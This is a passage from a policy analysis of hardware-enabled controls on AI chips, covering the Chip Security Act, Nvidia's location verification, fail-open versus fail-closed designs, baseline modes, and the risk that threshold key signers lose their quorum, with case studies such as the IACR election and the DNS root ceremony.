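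The amendment also has a rule of construction, a clause that guides how courts and officials read the rest. Under it, nothing in the section directs the Secretary of Commerce to require mechanisms that may "hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would confine a chip to an approved area.) *The Chip Security Act*, by the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, states that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The June wording is weaker. It does not direct the Secretary to require these mechanisms, but it does not ban the Secretary from doing so, and the next few lines preserve the department's other powers under export law. A Secretary who wanted chips to fail closed would have to find the authority elsewhere, or argue that the power to add "enhanced" mechanisms later was broad enough. The amendment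 also drops the 2025 study of ways to modify illicit chips, and the Secretary "may" rather than "shall" impose whatever the later studies recommend.

The Act also wouldn't apply to chips in the United States. The Secretary could waive any requirement that placed an undue burden on American competitiveness if certain other conditions were met, but would first have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

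As of December 5, 2026, the Act is not law. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defense bill (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled support for adding the chip measures (Political Wire 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). His was the last approval needed to include them (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Congressional leaders had not released the final text by December 4. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act has good prospects, but negotiators could still change the kill-switch clause or the reporting rule.

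### Nvidia's location checks for overseas clouds

Nvidia has begun to build its own reporting scheme. On November 30, 2026, it announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, so that they can verify the identity and location of their hardware for government audits. The software had been optional, and Nvidia says it now covers more than 100,000 data center chips.

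The tool is a practical example of failing open. Nvidia's servers compare each chip's attestation report with reference values and return a pass or a fail, daily or on demand. According to Nvidia's technical introduction, the software can only read information, so a failed check appears on a dashboard and the chip keeps running. These signed checks work only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Owners of older Hopper chips, such as the H100, can use the monitoring but can't offer the same proof.

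Location verification has other gaps. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers, or what happens to a company that declines. The same article cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that location checks based on signal delay are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not one data center from its neighbor. A location check also cannot reveal who is renting the chip.

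Nvidia's one strong means of enforcement is refusing to sell more chips. An overseas cloud company that wants the next generation has a strong reason to keep its reports in order. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) interviewed Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American computer supplier with a hub in Malaysia. Rudometkin worried that new US export rules would slow business with honest customers, but said the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped it get approval to sell. One supplier is weak evidence, but the reaction fits the view that businesses will accept monitoring in return for access. There is no comparable evidence yet for chips that would stop running.

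### Agreements that rely on verification alone

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Onni Aarne and James Petrie describe how states could use the same approach with one another. A group of states, ideally including all that can make AI chips, would fit at least a large share of their data center chips with hardware that can prove how the chips are used. The states would agree on rules for developing AI and show one another that they were following them. The chips would not block forbidden computations. A state that broke the rules, or stopped proving that it followed them, would face retaliation, and the others would probably abandon the rules too.

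Aarne and Petrie think this arrangement would probably be more stable than a ruleset that the chips enforce, though it sounds flimsier. Their argument depends on how much a state gains by being the first to cheat. In a simplified version of their model of a race between two blocs, the present balance of power has a value of 1, winning the race has a value of 1.5, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe has a value of 0. If cheating first gives a bloc a 75% chance of winning, then cheating is worth 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 when the race is safe, which is better than the present balance. If the race also carries a chance of catastrophe that would ruin both sides, cheating stops being worthwhile once that chance passes about 11% (Aarne and Petrie put the figure at around 10%). If cheating first gives only a 65% chance of winning, it is worth 0.975, which is less than the present balance even when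 the race is perfectly safe.

The type of agreement affects that first number. If the chips enforce the rules, a bloc that has secretly learned to unlock its own chips can pull ahead while its rival's chips are still restricted, and the rival may need a long time to unlock them. If the agreement relies on verification alone, the rival can respond as soon as it detects the cheating, because its chips aren't restricted. An agreement that anyone can leave at once therefore gives a smaller lead to whoever leaves first. It also avoids the risk of deadlock over the next ruleset, because the chips don't depend on a ruleset that expires.

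Aarne and Petrie also argue that a government can abuse licenses by singling out an owner it dislikes. They say verification gives governments no new power to switch anything off, and an owner always knows what it is proving and can refuse an unlawful demand.

The model assumes that each side detects cheating quickly and that neither can gain a decisive advantage before then. Aarne and Petrie accept that verification alone would be dangerous if a state could do irreparable damage, or secure a permanent lead, within hours of breaking the rules. They considered this implausible in April 2025. AI systems now do far more work in a day than they did then, and the assumption that a few hours is too short for a decisive advantage is the one in the argument most likely to go out of date.

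### Voluntary updates and ratchets

A chip can enforce rules without depending on fresh signatures if its owner may decline new rulesets. In the voluntary version that Aarne and Petrie consider, the current ruleset never expires. Owners prove which ruleset they are running, and other states press them to update. If the signers disappear, the chips keep running under the last rules they received.

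The difficulty is that everyone has to switch to new rules at about the same time. If a chip can return to older firmware, its owner can prove that it has installed the new rules and then quietly go back to the old ones. Designers can block such rollbacks, but then a state can delay its own update until the others have installed theirs, and for a while it will be the only one able to do what the new rules forbid.

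A ratchet allows the rules on a chip to loosen but never tighten. Voluntary updates create one almost automatically, because owners who can refuse a new ruleset will accept it only if it permits something useful. Owners then don't need to fear that a later update will make their chips require permission from a remote server. If the signers are lost, owners keep the permissions they already have but can't get new ones.

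The drawback of a ratchet is that regulators can't add a restriction when researchers discover a new danger, or force owners to repair a security flaw in the rules. A ratchet makes most sense when the starting rules are strict. Aarne and Petrie imagine a major AI accident that convinces governments of the danger but leaves them unsure of its extent. New chips might then refuse all large computations except those on an approved list, which would grow as evidence came in. The first of these chips would go to data centers that run finished models, where a short list would be enough. If the signers vanished early on, the chips would keep running, but the only large computations they allowed would be the few approved by then.

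### Chips beyond the reach of the law

Reports do little to deter people no court can reach. According to Faisal, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3 that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. The CAIS Action Fund cites an estimate that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. That is more than Fleet Intelligence covers today, and fourteen times the size of the 10,000-chip secret projects that Petrie designed the embedded off-switch to prevent. The CAIS Action Fund also reassures buyers that a location-checked chip would keep processing AI workloads exactly as designed even after a move, which means it would keep working for smugglers too.

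The best reply is that smuggled chips usually pass through people whom the law, or at least the manufacturer, can reach, often a reseller or a cloud company that hopes to buy more. If 2,000 chips stop reporting a month after delivery, the manufacturer knows which customer received them and can hold the next shipment. Reporting does not recover the first batch, but it can prevent smugglers from getting a steady supply. A strict lock may also fail, at least while licensing depends on firmware that a well-equipped state could attack.

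This reply fails against a buyer who needs only one batch, such as a group that wants 10,000 chips for one dangerous project, because that buyer will not care about losing its supplier. It also does not help with chips that a state falsely claims to have lost. For those, Aarne and Petrie suggest adding operating licenses to an agreement based on verification, so that governments could refuse licenses to chips that nobody can account for. Huizenga's amendment would let Commerce vary its requirements by region and by company. A government could combine the two ideas by making reporting the general rule and requiring licenses where chips tend to disappear, though it would again have to look after a set of license keys.

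### When an agreement collapses

If a verification agreement breaks down, every chip it covered can be used without restriction the same day. By then, companies may have spent years building data centers under rules that made the expansion seem safe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that binding rulesets would help prevent such a sudden collapse, in which states rush to use methods they had banned.

Supporters of failing open can answer that the readiness of everyone's chips also discourages each state from leaving the agreement. That works against a deliberate exit by one of two rivals who watch each other closely, but less well among a dozen states, where one may leave through miscalculation or a change of government and the rest may follow out of fear. Slowing that rush would then be very valuable, and a reporting scheme cannot do it.

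An accidental collapse is easier to survive. If the body that runs the checks loses its funding or its offices burn down, the states can go on verifying one another's chips, as long as they have kept copies of the public keys. They would need a new body to vouch for the keys of newly made chips, but they could set it up while the old checks continued.

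## The case for a reduced mode that no one can withdraw

A chip could also fall back on a permanent baseline ruleset when its license or ruleset expires. Petrie and colleagues compare this to a bill of rights. A regulator could still refuse to let an owner train a large model, but it could not block the small or harmless computing that the baseline protects. That computing would also remain available if a fire destroyed the regulator's keys.

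A baseline reduces what people can gain by attacking the signers. Stopping the signers from issuing licenses gives nobody a new permission, because the baseline was already available. Owners with full licenses lose them. A saboteur who wants to disable other people's chips also does less damage than if the chips stopped completely.

A reduced mode that no one can withdraw could also make disputes among signers less dangerous. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie suggest that states might give up their vetoes over new rulesets if their chips could revert to the baseline instead, and that lifetime extensions might become unnecessary. But they expect major states to reject any arrangement that could keep them out of frontier AI research indefinitely.

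### Slower chips

The simplest baseline slows the chip down. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a minimal set of rules that partly throttles performance and that nobody can revoke. Switching off some of a chip's cores would throttle it, but would slow nearly every program it runs.

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* describes a more selective method. A language model first reads the whole prompt at once, a phase called prefill that takes a lot of calculation. It then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, a phase called decode, and spends much of that time waiting for data from memory. The researchers simulated an Nvidia A100, an older data center chip, and restricted its L2 cache, a fast memory that all the cores share. Leaving only an eighth of the cache available slowed prefill by 80% and decode by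 3%. Making the cache take eight times as long to respond slowed decode by 80% and prefill by 3%. Six ordinary programs, for tasks such as scientific computing and graphics, generally slowed by far less than 80%.

These controls were designed for emergencies, in which a trusted authority might send a signed command to slow a misbehaving model. An owner could block that command, so a baseline would instead have to keep the chip slow by default until a valid license lifts the restriction.

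An owner with enough chips can make up for lost speed. If each chip loses 80% of its performance, 100,000 chips still do the work of 20,000 at full speed. At 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second per full-speed chip and 40% utilization, they could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in under five months. The simulations covered only inference (running finished models), but training relies on the same kind of large matrix multiplication as prefill. A throttle deep enough to prevent a training run of that size would leave a small owner with almost no computing power.

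### Small clusters

A baseline could instead allow any computation on a small enough cluster of chips. Petrie and colleagues argue that such a cluster would be too weak to do anything highly dangerous, or no more powerful than the ungoverned hardware that malicious people could obtain. They accept that some small computations might be dangerous, but think restricting them is largely futile.

To enforce the limit, each chip has to know which other chips it is working with. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes a security processor for each chip that encrypts everything the chip sends:

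1. The operator declares which chips will exchange data.
2. Each security processor obtains the public keys of the chips it will send data to.
3. It generates a random session key and sends an encrypted copy to each of those chips.
4. The chips use these session keys to decrypt one another's data. Any other chip receives data it cannot read.

In one version of the second step, an outside governance system approves the list and supplies the public keys. A baseline could not depend on that system, because there might be nobody left to run it. The other version uses a table of public keys stored on site. The security processors could then refuse to form a group larger than the baseline allows.

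They would also have to limit how much data leaves the group, or an owner could join many small clusters into a large one. It is hard to say how low this limit should be. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with neighboring chips, but *DiLoCoX* (2025) describes pre-training a model with 107 billion parameters over links about 7,000 times slower. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) considers bandwidth caps a weak defense in general. Ansari found no published analysis of what limit would prevent frontier training while permitting legitimate high-performance computing.

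A reduced mode must also allow for broken chips. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish a fixed set of chips that can communicate at high speed only with one another from an adjustable cap that a trusted authority can raise or lower. A fixed set suits a baseline because it needs no continuing authority, but O'Gara and colleagues leave open how an owner could securely replace a failed chip. Rahman cites 419 hardware failures at Meta among 16,384 H100s in 54 days, or about one per 50,000 hours of chip use. At that rate, a 64-chip cluster would have about 11 failures a year. Some might need only a repair or a restart, but without replacements the cluster would gradually shrink.

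### What 64 chips can do in a year

The following example is illustrative, since nobody has settled on a size for the baseline. Suppose it allows clusters of 64 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, which is about the speed of an H100. If the chips achieve 40% of that speed in practice, then in a year of about 3.15 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds the cluster performs

64 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10<sup>7</sup> ≈ 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

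California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, covers developers who train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The cluster would need 124 years to perform that many. The table compares this threshold with others and with training totals from Rahman, some of which are estimates. The last column assumes 64 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, which are 2.25 times as fast.

| Training run or threshold | Operations | 64 chips at H100 speed | 64 GB200 chips |
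|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B, similar in quality to Llama-2-70B | 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 7 months | 3 months |
| Limit in a proposed treaty | 10<sup>24</sup> | 15 months | 7 months |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 4 years | 22 months |
| EU AI Act threshold for extra safety duties | 10<sup>25</sup> | 12 years | 5.5 years |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 26 years | 12 years |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 82 years | 36 years |
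| SB 53 threshold | 10<sup>26</sup> | 124 years | 55 years |

A cap on the number of chips therefore becomes looser with each new generation of hardware. A cap on the cluster's total operations per second would avoid this.

The table also understates what the cluster could train today, because it counts operations without adjusting for better training methods. Rahman uses an estimate that pretraining becomes three times as efficient each year. If that rate has held since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, matching GPT-4 in late 2026 would take about 3.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, or five months on the slower cluster. This is a rough extrapolation, and some improvements may not help as much at small scale. Still, it suggests that in 2026 a 64-chip baseline would prevent an owner from training a new frontier model on one cluster, but perhaps not a model as good as the best of early 2023.

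The baseline would restrict the use of existing models much less. Generating one token takes roughly two operations for each of the model's parameters. Suppose the cluster runs a model with 70 billion parameters, and the chips reach only 4% of their top speed because they have to wait for memory. The cluster would still generate about 18,000 tokens a second, enough for 1.6 million answers of 1,000 tokens each day. With 80 gigabytes of memory on each H100, it could also hold a model with a trillion parameters, which needs about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. An owner who already had a copy of a powerful model could therefore keep using it after the license expired, and an owner of 100,000 chips could run it on more than 1,500 such clusters.

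Owners could modify these models too, by fine-tuning them, which means training them further. The proposed treaty in the table would also ban fine-tuning above 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a total the 64-chip cluster could reach in about 45 days.

### Workloads approved for good

A baseline can also protect particular programs, whatever the size of the cluster. Petrie and colleagues suggest that authorities could sign a specific workload as safe, such as a particular model with particular safeguards, or a common scientific simulation. The signature would not expire. Before running the workload, the chip would check that the program, model and safeguards matched what the authorities had signed.

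Any change to these files, including a security fix, would invalidate the signature. While the signers were available, they could sign the new version. Once they were gone, a hospital could keep using its approved software but could not install an improved version under the same permission.

Petrie and colleagues warn that irrevocable approval is risky, because people may not discover how dangerous a model is until long after its release. The risk is greater for a general-purpose chatbot than for a program that only looks for tumors in scans, because approving the chatbot permits every use its safeguards fail to prevent, including uses nobody had thought of when it was approved.

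They also say that the authorities would have to choose carefully who may sign. A state that could approve its own workloads could exempt itself from international rules, but if every state had to agree, few workloads might ever qualify. The signing keys would also need better protection than ordinary license keys, because a thief could use them to grant permissions that never expired.

### Treating research and deployment differently

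Petrie and colleagues point out that if authorities approved most popular models in this way, most chips used for inference could operate without a license. An owner would need a license only to develop AI or do other computing that the baseline did not cover. These chips would then normally run in the baseline mode.

Aarne and Petrie consider a similar split when discussing vetoes. Chips for AI research would need a current ruleset that all the major states had approved, so any of those states could halt research by refusing to sign. Chips that provide services would follow a baseline that prevented their use for research. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome such a veto, since advanced AI could affect everyone.

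This arrangement would greatly reduce the harm from lost keys. AI laboratories would have to stop their largest projects, but a hospital or bank using approved software might not notice the loss for months. Owners would also find many faults in the baseline through daily use while the signers could still approve repairs. A reduced mode that chips entered only in emergencies would get much less testing.

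Research is hard to separate from deployment. Developers run models to test them, generate training data and write code, so chips that only run finished models can still contribute to research. A cluster limit would also permit some training, as the 64-chip example shows. A list of approved workloads would separate the two more clearly, but it would exclude a small company with a harmless new program. Companies also move chips between training and serving customers as demand changes. They could keep doing so if the distinction depended on whether a chip had a license rather than on how the manufacturer had built it.

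### Mistakes that nobody can fix

A baseline that no one can withdraw is also hard to correct. If the authorities could force owners to install a corrected baseline, they could also force them to install one that allowed nothing. Without that power, they have no reliable way to close a loophole. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* says that fixing a security flaw in the fallback rules would require users' cooperation, and those exploiting the flaw have the least reason to cooperate.

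A regulator could issue full licenses only to owners who had installed the latest baseline, and most commercial data centers would probably install it. But the old version would remain on chips whose owners did not want a license, including anyone who had bought them to exploit the flaw. If the signers disappeared before approving a repair, even willing owners could not install one.

A limit that was set correctly can also become too loose as training grows more efficient. If efficiency triples every year, then in about four and a half years the cluster's 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations will achieve as much as 10<sup>26</sup> do now. If a strict treaty slowed the improvement to 50% a year, as Rahman assumes, this would take about 12 years. Aarne and Petrie recognize that a fixed limit on operations could eventually allow dangerous work, but add that the same will be true of older chips with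 no controls. While those chips remain plentiful, a small baseline adds little to the danger.

Designers could make the limit tighten on a schedule set in advance, but a schedule fast enough to offset gains in efficiency could soon leave owners without a useful baseline. If efficiency tripled each year, the limit would have to fall by two-thirds a year, from 64 chips to 21 after one year, seven after two and two after three.

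The starting level is also a problem. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that a generous baseline would limit what the mechanism could govern, while a strict one would be almost the same as having none. An owner whose work fits within the baseline loses nothing by defying the regulator, while one who needs a little more is almost as badly off as if the chip had stopped. A baseline can work well only if the legitimate uses it is meant to protect need far less computing than the uses it should prevent. Reading medical scans takes far less computing than training frontier models, but the difference between small research projects and misuse of an existing model is much smaller.

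Aarne and Petrie conclude that a baseline would be "technically very challenging" to build in early versions of the technology, although designers could perhaps add one later. The permanent rules would have to work correctly from the start, and the chip would have to recognize its cluster or workload without outside help. The first governed chips might therefore have no baseline when the signing organizations have the least experience looking after their keys.

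### Which services could keep running

The table gives rough judgments about four services that might depend on governed chips. The judgments assume that one of three restrictions is used alone: a throttle that slows language models by 80%, a 64-chip cluster with a low limit on outgoing data, or a list of approved workloads.

| Service | Throttled chips | 64-chip clusters | Approved workloads only |
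|---|---|---|---|
| Software that reads hospital scans | Continues, perhaps with delays | Continues | Continues, without updates |
| Bank fraud detection, retrained weekly | May be too slow to check every payment | Continues | Becomes less accurate as fraud changes |
| Weather simulation on thousands of chips | Depends on the type of throttle | Stops, or produces a coarser forecast | Continues, if approved in advance |
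| Chatbot with millions of users | Serves about a fifth as many requests | Continues, divided among many clusters | Continues with the approved model |

A limit on outgoing data would barely hinder services that produce text. At about four bytes per token, the cluster in the example would send out less than one megabit a second. A hospital could still bring in large scans, because the limit would not apply to incoming data. Services that produce images or video would need a higher limit, which would also make it easier to combine clusters for training.

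The type of throttle matters for work such as weather simulation. In the Princeton simulations, restricting the small memory within each core sharply slowed one of the six ordinary programs, but restricting the shared L2 cache had much less effect on it. That program repeatedly updates each point on a grid using the values of neighboring points, as many weather models do.

A baseline that allowed both small clusters and approved workloads could keep all four services running. The cluster rule would let the bank retrain its fraud model, and a permanent approval would let the weather service use thousands of chips. But the weather service would have to get its program approved while signers were still available, so a government would need to list its essential workloads well before any keys went missing.

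## How often signers lose keys, fall short of a quorum or disappear

The harm each default does depends on how often honest signers fail to sign. A fail-closed chip poses little risk to an owner who would lose authorization once in ten thousand years, but an owner who would lose it every decade has good reason to want a baseline. There is no chip licensing authority to study, so any estimate has to come from a probability model and from other organizations that divide control of a key among several people. The model gives tiny risks for a well-chosen threshold, but some of these organizations have had problems that it does not predict, because their signers depended on the same equipment or code.

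### The chance of losing a quorum

Suppose each of n signers has a probability q of losing its key in a given year, and one loss makes the others no more likely. Under a k-of-n threshold, the group can no longer sign once n − k + 1 keys are gone. The probability of that is the sum, for every number of losses i from n − k + 1 up to n, of

C(n, i) × q<sup>i</sup> × (1 − q)<sup>n − i</sup>

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i signers lose their keys.

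Take five signers and a loss rate of 2% a year, a round number chosen for illustration. If all five must sign, the group fails unless every key survives, so the risk is 1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup>, or about 9.6% a year. A 4-of-5 group fails only if two keys go, which has a chance of about 0.4%. For 3-of-5, three must go:

10 × 0.02<sup>3</sup> × 0.98<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.02<sup>4</sup> × 0.98 + 0.02<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.008%

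That is about once in 13,000 years.

These figures assume that the group starts each year with five working keys. If nobody replaces lost keys, each key has a 9.6% chance of being lost within five years, and the chance that a 3-of-5 group has lost its quorum by then rises to about 0.8%, compared with 0.04% with yearly replacement. Yearly replacement doesn't help a 5-of-5 group, because losing one key prevents it from approving anything, including a new signer.

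### Lower thresholds and theft

A lower threshold protects against lost keys but also means a thief needs to steal fewer of them. The last column of this table assumes, again for illustration, that thieves have a 2% chance of copying each key in a given year.

| Threshold | Lockout within one year | Lockout within five years, no replacements | Thief can forge licenses within one year |
|---|---|---|---|
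| 5-of-5 | 9.6% | 40% | 0.0000003% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.4% | 8% | 0.00008% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.008% | 0.8% | 0.008% |
| 2-of-5 | 0.00008% | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| 1-of-5 | 0.0000003% | 0.0008% | 9.6% |

The two risks are equal at 3-of-5, where three losses lock the group out and three thefts let an outsider sign. A bare majority is therefore a natural starting point for anyone who fears both about equally. The figures in the theft column are probably too low, though, because keys go missing more or less at random, while a thief picks the most careless signers and keeps trying. A thief who copies a key also leaves the original in place, so the signers may not know that someone already has two keys and needs only one more.

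Signers who hold shares of a single key can make old copies of those shares useless. In a 3-of-5 scheme, each share is a point on a parabola whose height at zero is the secret key. Any three points fix the parabola, but two reveal nothing about the key. *REACTIVE*, a paper by Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira on the people who hold the keys to electronic elections, describes a refresh in which the holders add a second, random parabola whose height at zero is zero. This changes every share but not the key, so a thief cannot combine a share stolen before the refresh with one stolen after it. Similar procedures can exclude a lost share and create a new one. The public key stays the same, which would suit chips like Petrie's that have it built into their circuitry. The signers must do all this while at least k shares (three in this example) still work.

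Splitting a key also adds complexity, and experts have made mistakes in designing ways to do it. Benaloh and his colleagues found that one of the few published methods for creating a shared election key at any threshold was insecure, even though it had a security proof. In a 3-of-3 group, two dishonest holders could choose the final key themselves, and the honest third holder's checks would still pass. The scheme in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* avoids this particular danger because each signer has a separate key and the chip counts signatures.

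### The cryptographers' election

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) held its 2025 leadership election on Helios, an online system that encrypts each ballot. Three trustees each held part of the key, and the count required all three parts. After voting closed on November 16, two trustees supplied their parts, but the third had permanently lost theirs. *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025), a post to a cryptography mailing list, reproduces the IACR's announcement. In it, the IACR blamed "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and said that the result was technically impossible to obtain.

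The unanimous rule was deliberate, because it stopped any two trustees from colluding to read people's votes. Heise online's *WTF* remarks that the cryptographers seem to have considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. If each trustee independently has a 2% chance of losing their key, a 3-of-3 rule fails 5.9% of the time.

The association voided the election and ran it again from November 21 to December 20. *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* (Turner, 2025) reports that it also adopted a 2-of-3 threshold and promised clearer written procedures, and that the trustee resigned. The new threshold cuts the risk of lockout to about 0.12%, but any two trustees can now collude. A commenter on *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) proposed 3-of-5 instead. Two colluding trustees could not decrypt the votes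 under that threshold, and the count could go ahead even if two keys were lost. However, three colluding trustees could decrypt them, and there are ten possible groups of three among five trustees, compared with one among three.

The association's record allows a rough check on the 2% figure. The association stopped using paper ballots after 2008, and the results of its 2022 election show an ordinary count of 645 votes (IACR, 2022). If it has held one online election a year, always with three trustees, and nobody had lost a key before 2025, then that year's loss was the first in 51 trustee terms, a rate of almost exactly 2%. The match is mostly luck, because one loss in 51 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 10%. At 10%, a 3-of-5 group would have a 0.9% chance of losing its quorum each year, more than a hundred times the chance at 2%. The trustees also needed their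 keys for only about a month, while license signers would have to keep theirs for years.

On the other hand, trustees don't use their election keys between the opening of the vote and the count, so they can lose one without noticing. People who sign licenses every day would discover a loss within a day, but those who sign a new ruleset every three months might not discover it until the next signing unless they tested their keys in between.

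The association could repair the damage in a month by switching to new keys and asking everyone to vote again, an option that signers for chips with a fixed public key don't have.

### The safe that would not open

In February 2020, a broken lock delayed a signing ceremony that much of the internet's security depends on. The domain name system translates names such as example.org into network addresses, and a chain of signatures protects its answers from forgery. The chain begins with a root key, kept in hardware security modules at sites in California and Virginia. Every three months, staff and volunteers from around the world meet at one of the two sites to sign the working keys for a coming quarter. The volunteers, called trusted community representatives, hold keys to deposit boxes that contain smart cards, and activating a module requires three of seven cards.

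On February 11, the day before a ceremony in California, staff were replacing the locks on the site's two safes when one lock accepted its combination but the bolt did not move. The repair was supposed to take a few hours, but the drilling took about 20 hours over two days, partly because it triggered the lock's defenses against burglars, according to *Root KSK Updates*. Its author, Davies, heads the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), which runs the ceremonies. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 40* (2020) records that the ceremony began at 5 p.m. on Saturday, February 15, which Davies counts as a four-day delay.

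Internet users noticed nothing, because the ceremony was for keys that would not come into use until April, about seven weeks later. If the drilling had failed, staff could have moved to the Virginia site, which IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) describes as a complete replica. But APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), an account by one of the volunteers, says that three of them could stay the extra days, exactly the minimum needed.

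Nobody had lost a key or refused to sign, so the 3-of-7 threshold made no difference. With a loss rate of 2%, the formula gives such a group about one chance in 15 million of losing its quorum in a year. That figure is correct for five cards being lost independently, but it does not account for the single safe door between the signers and their equipment.

The pandemic disrupted the next ceremony, ten weeks later. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) reports that organizers moved it from Virginia to California and that four volunteers sent their deposit-box keys to staff, who acted in their place. (ICANN is the nonprofit responsible for the domain name system.) Those present signed nine months of keys instead of three because nobody knew when they could next meet properly (The Register, 2020). In-person ceremonies resumed only in 2022, according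 to a timeline from NOG.FI, a Finnish group of network operators.

The root stayed signed, but the method is a little uncomfortable, because in an emergency the volunteers had to give staff the keys they hold to prevent staff from using the root key without them. Davies's last contingency plan is to hold a ceremony with fewer than three volunteers physically present. The facilities allow for that in a disaster, though Davies admits that the conditions were not well defined. A chip authority might reasonably want a similar emergency procedure, but foreign governments that had accepted the threshold as a safeguard would want to know who could declare the emergency.

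### The Parity freeze

No keys were lost in the most expensive of these cases, which involved multi-signature wallets that the software company Parity Technologies made for the cryptocurrency ether. Each wallet was a small program on the Ethereum network that released money only when enough of its owners had signed. To save space, every wallet relied on one shared library for most of its instructions.

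In July 2017 thieves used a flaw in Parity's wallets to steal about 150,000 ether. Parity released a corrected library but left it without an owner. On November 6 an anonymous user claimed ownership of the library and triggered a command that deleted it. According to Parity's post-mortem, this froze 587 wallets holding about 514,000 ether, worth roughly $150 million at the time. The owners still had their keys and could sign, but the code that would have acted on their signatures was gone.

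No choice of threshold would have helped them, because a 1-of-5 wallet froze just as completely as a 5-of-5 wallet. The freeze locked out 587 unrelated groups of signers in the same minute. Governed chips would also share the code that checks signatures, so a bug that made this code reject valid licenses would stop a whole generation of fail-closed chips even if every signer was available. The Parity library was itself a security fix, which suggests that the days after an urgent update are risky.

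### Why signers fail together

The quorum formula assumes that signers fail independently. That fits the cryptographers' election, where one trustee lost one key, but not the root ceremony, which depended on a single safe, or the Parity wallets, which depended on a single library. One way to account for shared causes is to add a probability c that a single event makes a quorum impossible in a given year. If the formula gives P, the total risk is c + (1 − c)P. When c is 0.5%, the risk for a 3-of-5 group rises from 0.008% to about 0.5%, and the shared event accounts for more than 98% of it. Adding two more signers of the same kind would barely change the total.

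Shared causes affect a unanimous group differently from one that can lose some keys. Suppose that whatever destroys one key destroys all of them, still with a probability of 2% a year. Every threshold then has a 2% chance of failing each year. For 5-of-5, that is an improvement on 9.6%, because one event threatens the group instead of five. For 3-of-5, it is about 250 times worse than the formula predicts. A hidden connection between signers therefore raises the risk most for the groups that the formula rates safest.

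Hardware is one such connection. In April 2023 IANA learned that the manufacturer of its security modules was leaving the business and had no successor product. IANA's *Root Zone KSK HSM Update* (2023) explains that it had chosen these modules partly because no other viable device met the highest US security certification, and that they could not export a private key to another company's device. This restriction protected the key from theft but also tied it to a discontinued product. IANA bought spares, looked into replacing the batteries, and went ahead with a new root key on the old equipment, but later abandoned that key. ICANN (2024) chose modules from another manufacturer, which required yet another key, and set October 11, 2026, three and a half years after the first warning, as the date when the root would begin to use that key alone. The change was possible because most of the computers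 that check the root's signatures can learn a new key automatically.

If five governments each bought the same certified module for their license keys, one manufacturer's bankruptcy or one faulty update could affect all five. Buying from different manufacturers would help, but strict certification rules may leave few to choose from.

Signers can also depend on the same staff and software without realizing it. Benaloh and colleagues found that election trustees typically use identical software from a single source and press the buttons they are told to press. In Franklin County, Idaho, in 2022, ordinary citizens served as trustees under a threshold scheme. The election administrator controlled the safes that held both the devices with their keys and the backup copies on thumb drives. Although several people nominally held keys, a fire could have destroyed every key, and a dishonest administrator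 could have taken them all. Benaloh and colleagues attribute this arrangement to incentives. People blame the organizer if a volunteer loses a key, so the organizer has good reason to keep copies of everything. An agency responsible for a country's AI chips would have a much stronger reason to do the same.

Swiss Post, which provides a voting system for Swiss elections, keeps four keys on machines with four different operating systems, so that one software flaw does not expose them all. But the teams in charge seem to work under a single authority, which could give them all the same order.

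That last connection is the hardest to remove when the signers are states or answer to them. The root key's volunteers come from many countries, but both sites are in the United States, so a court or agency there could halt the ceremonies even if the volunteers objected. Sanctions could forbid even a signer acting in good faith to provide licenses to owners in a particular country, or forbid a supplier to maintain a signer's equipment. In a war, a signer may be willing to sign but have no safe way to send the result.

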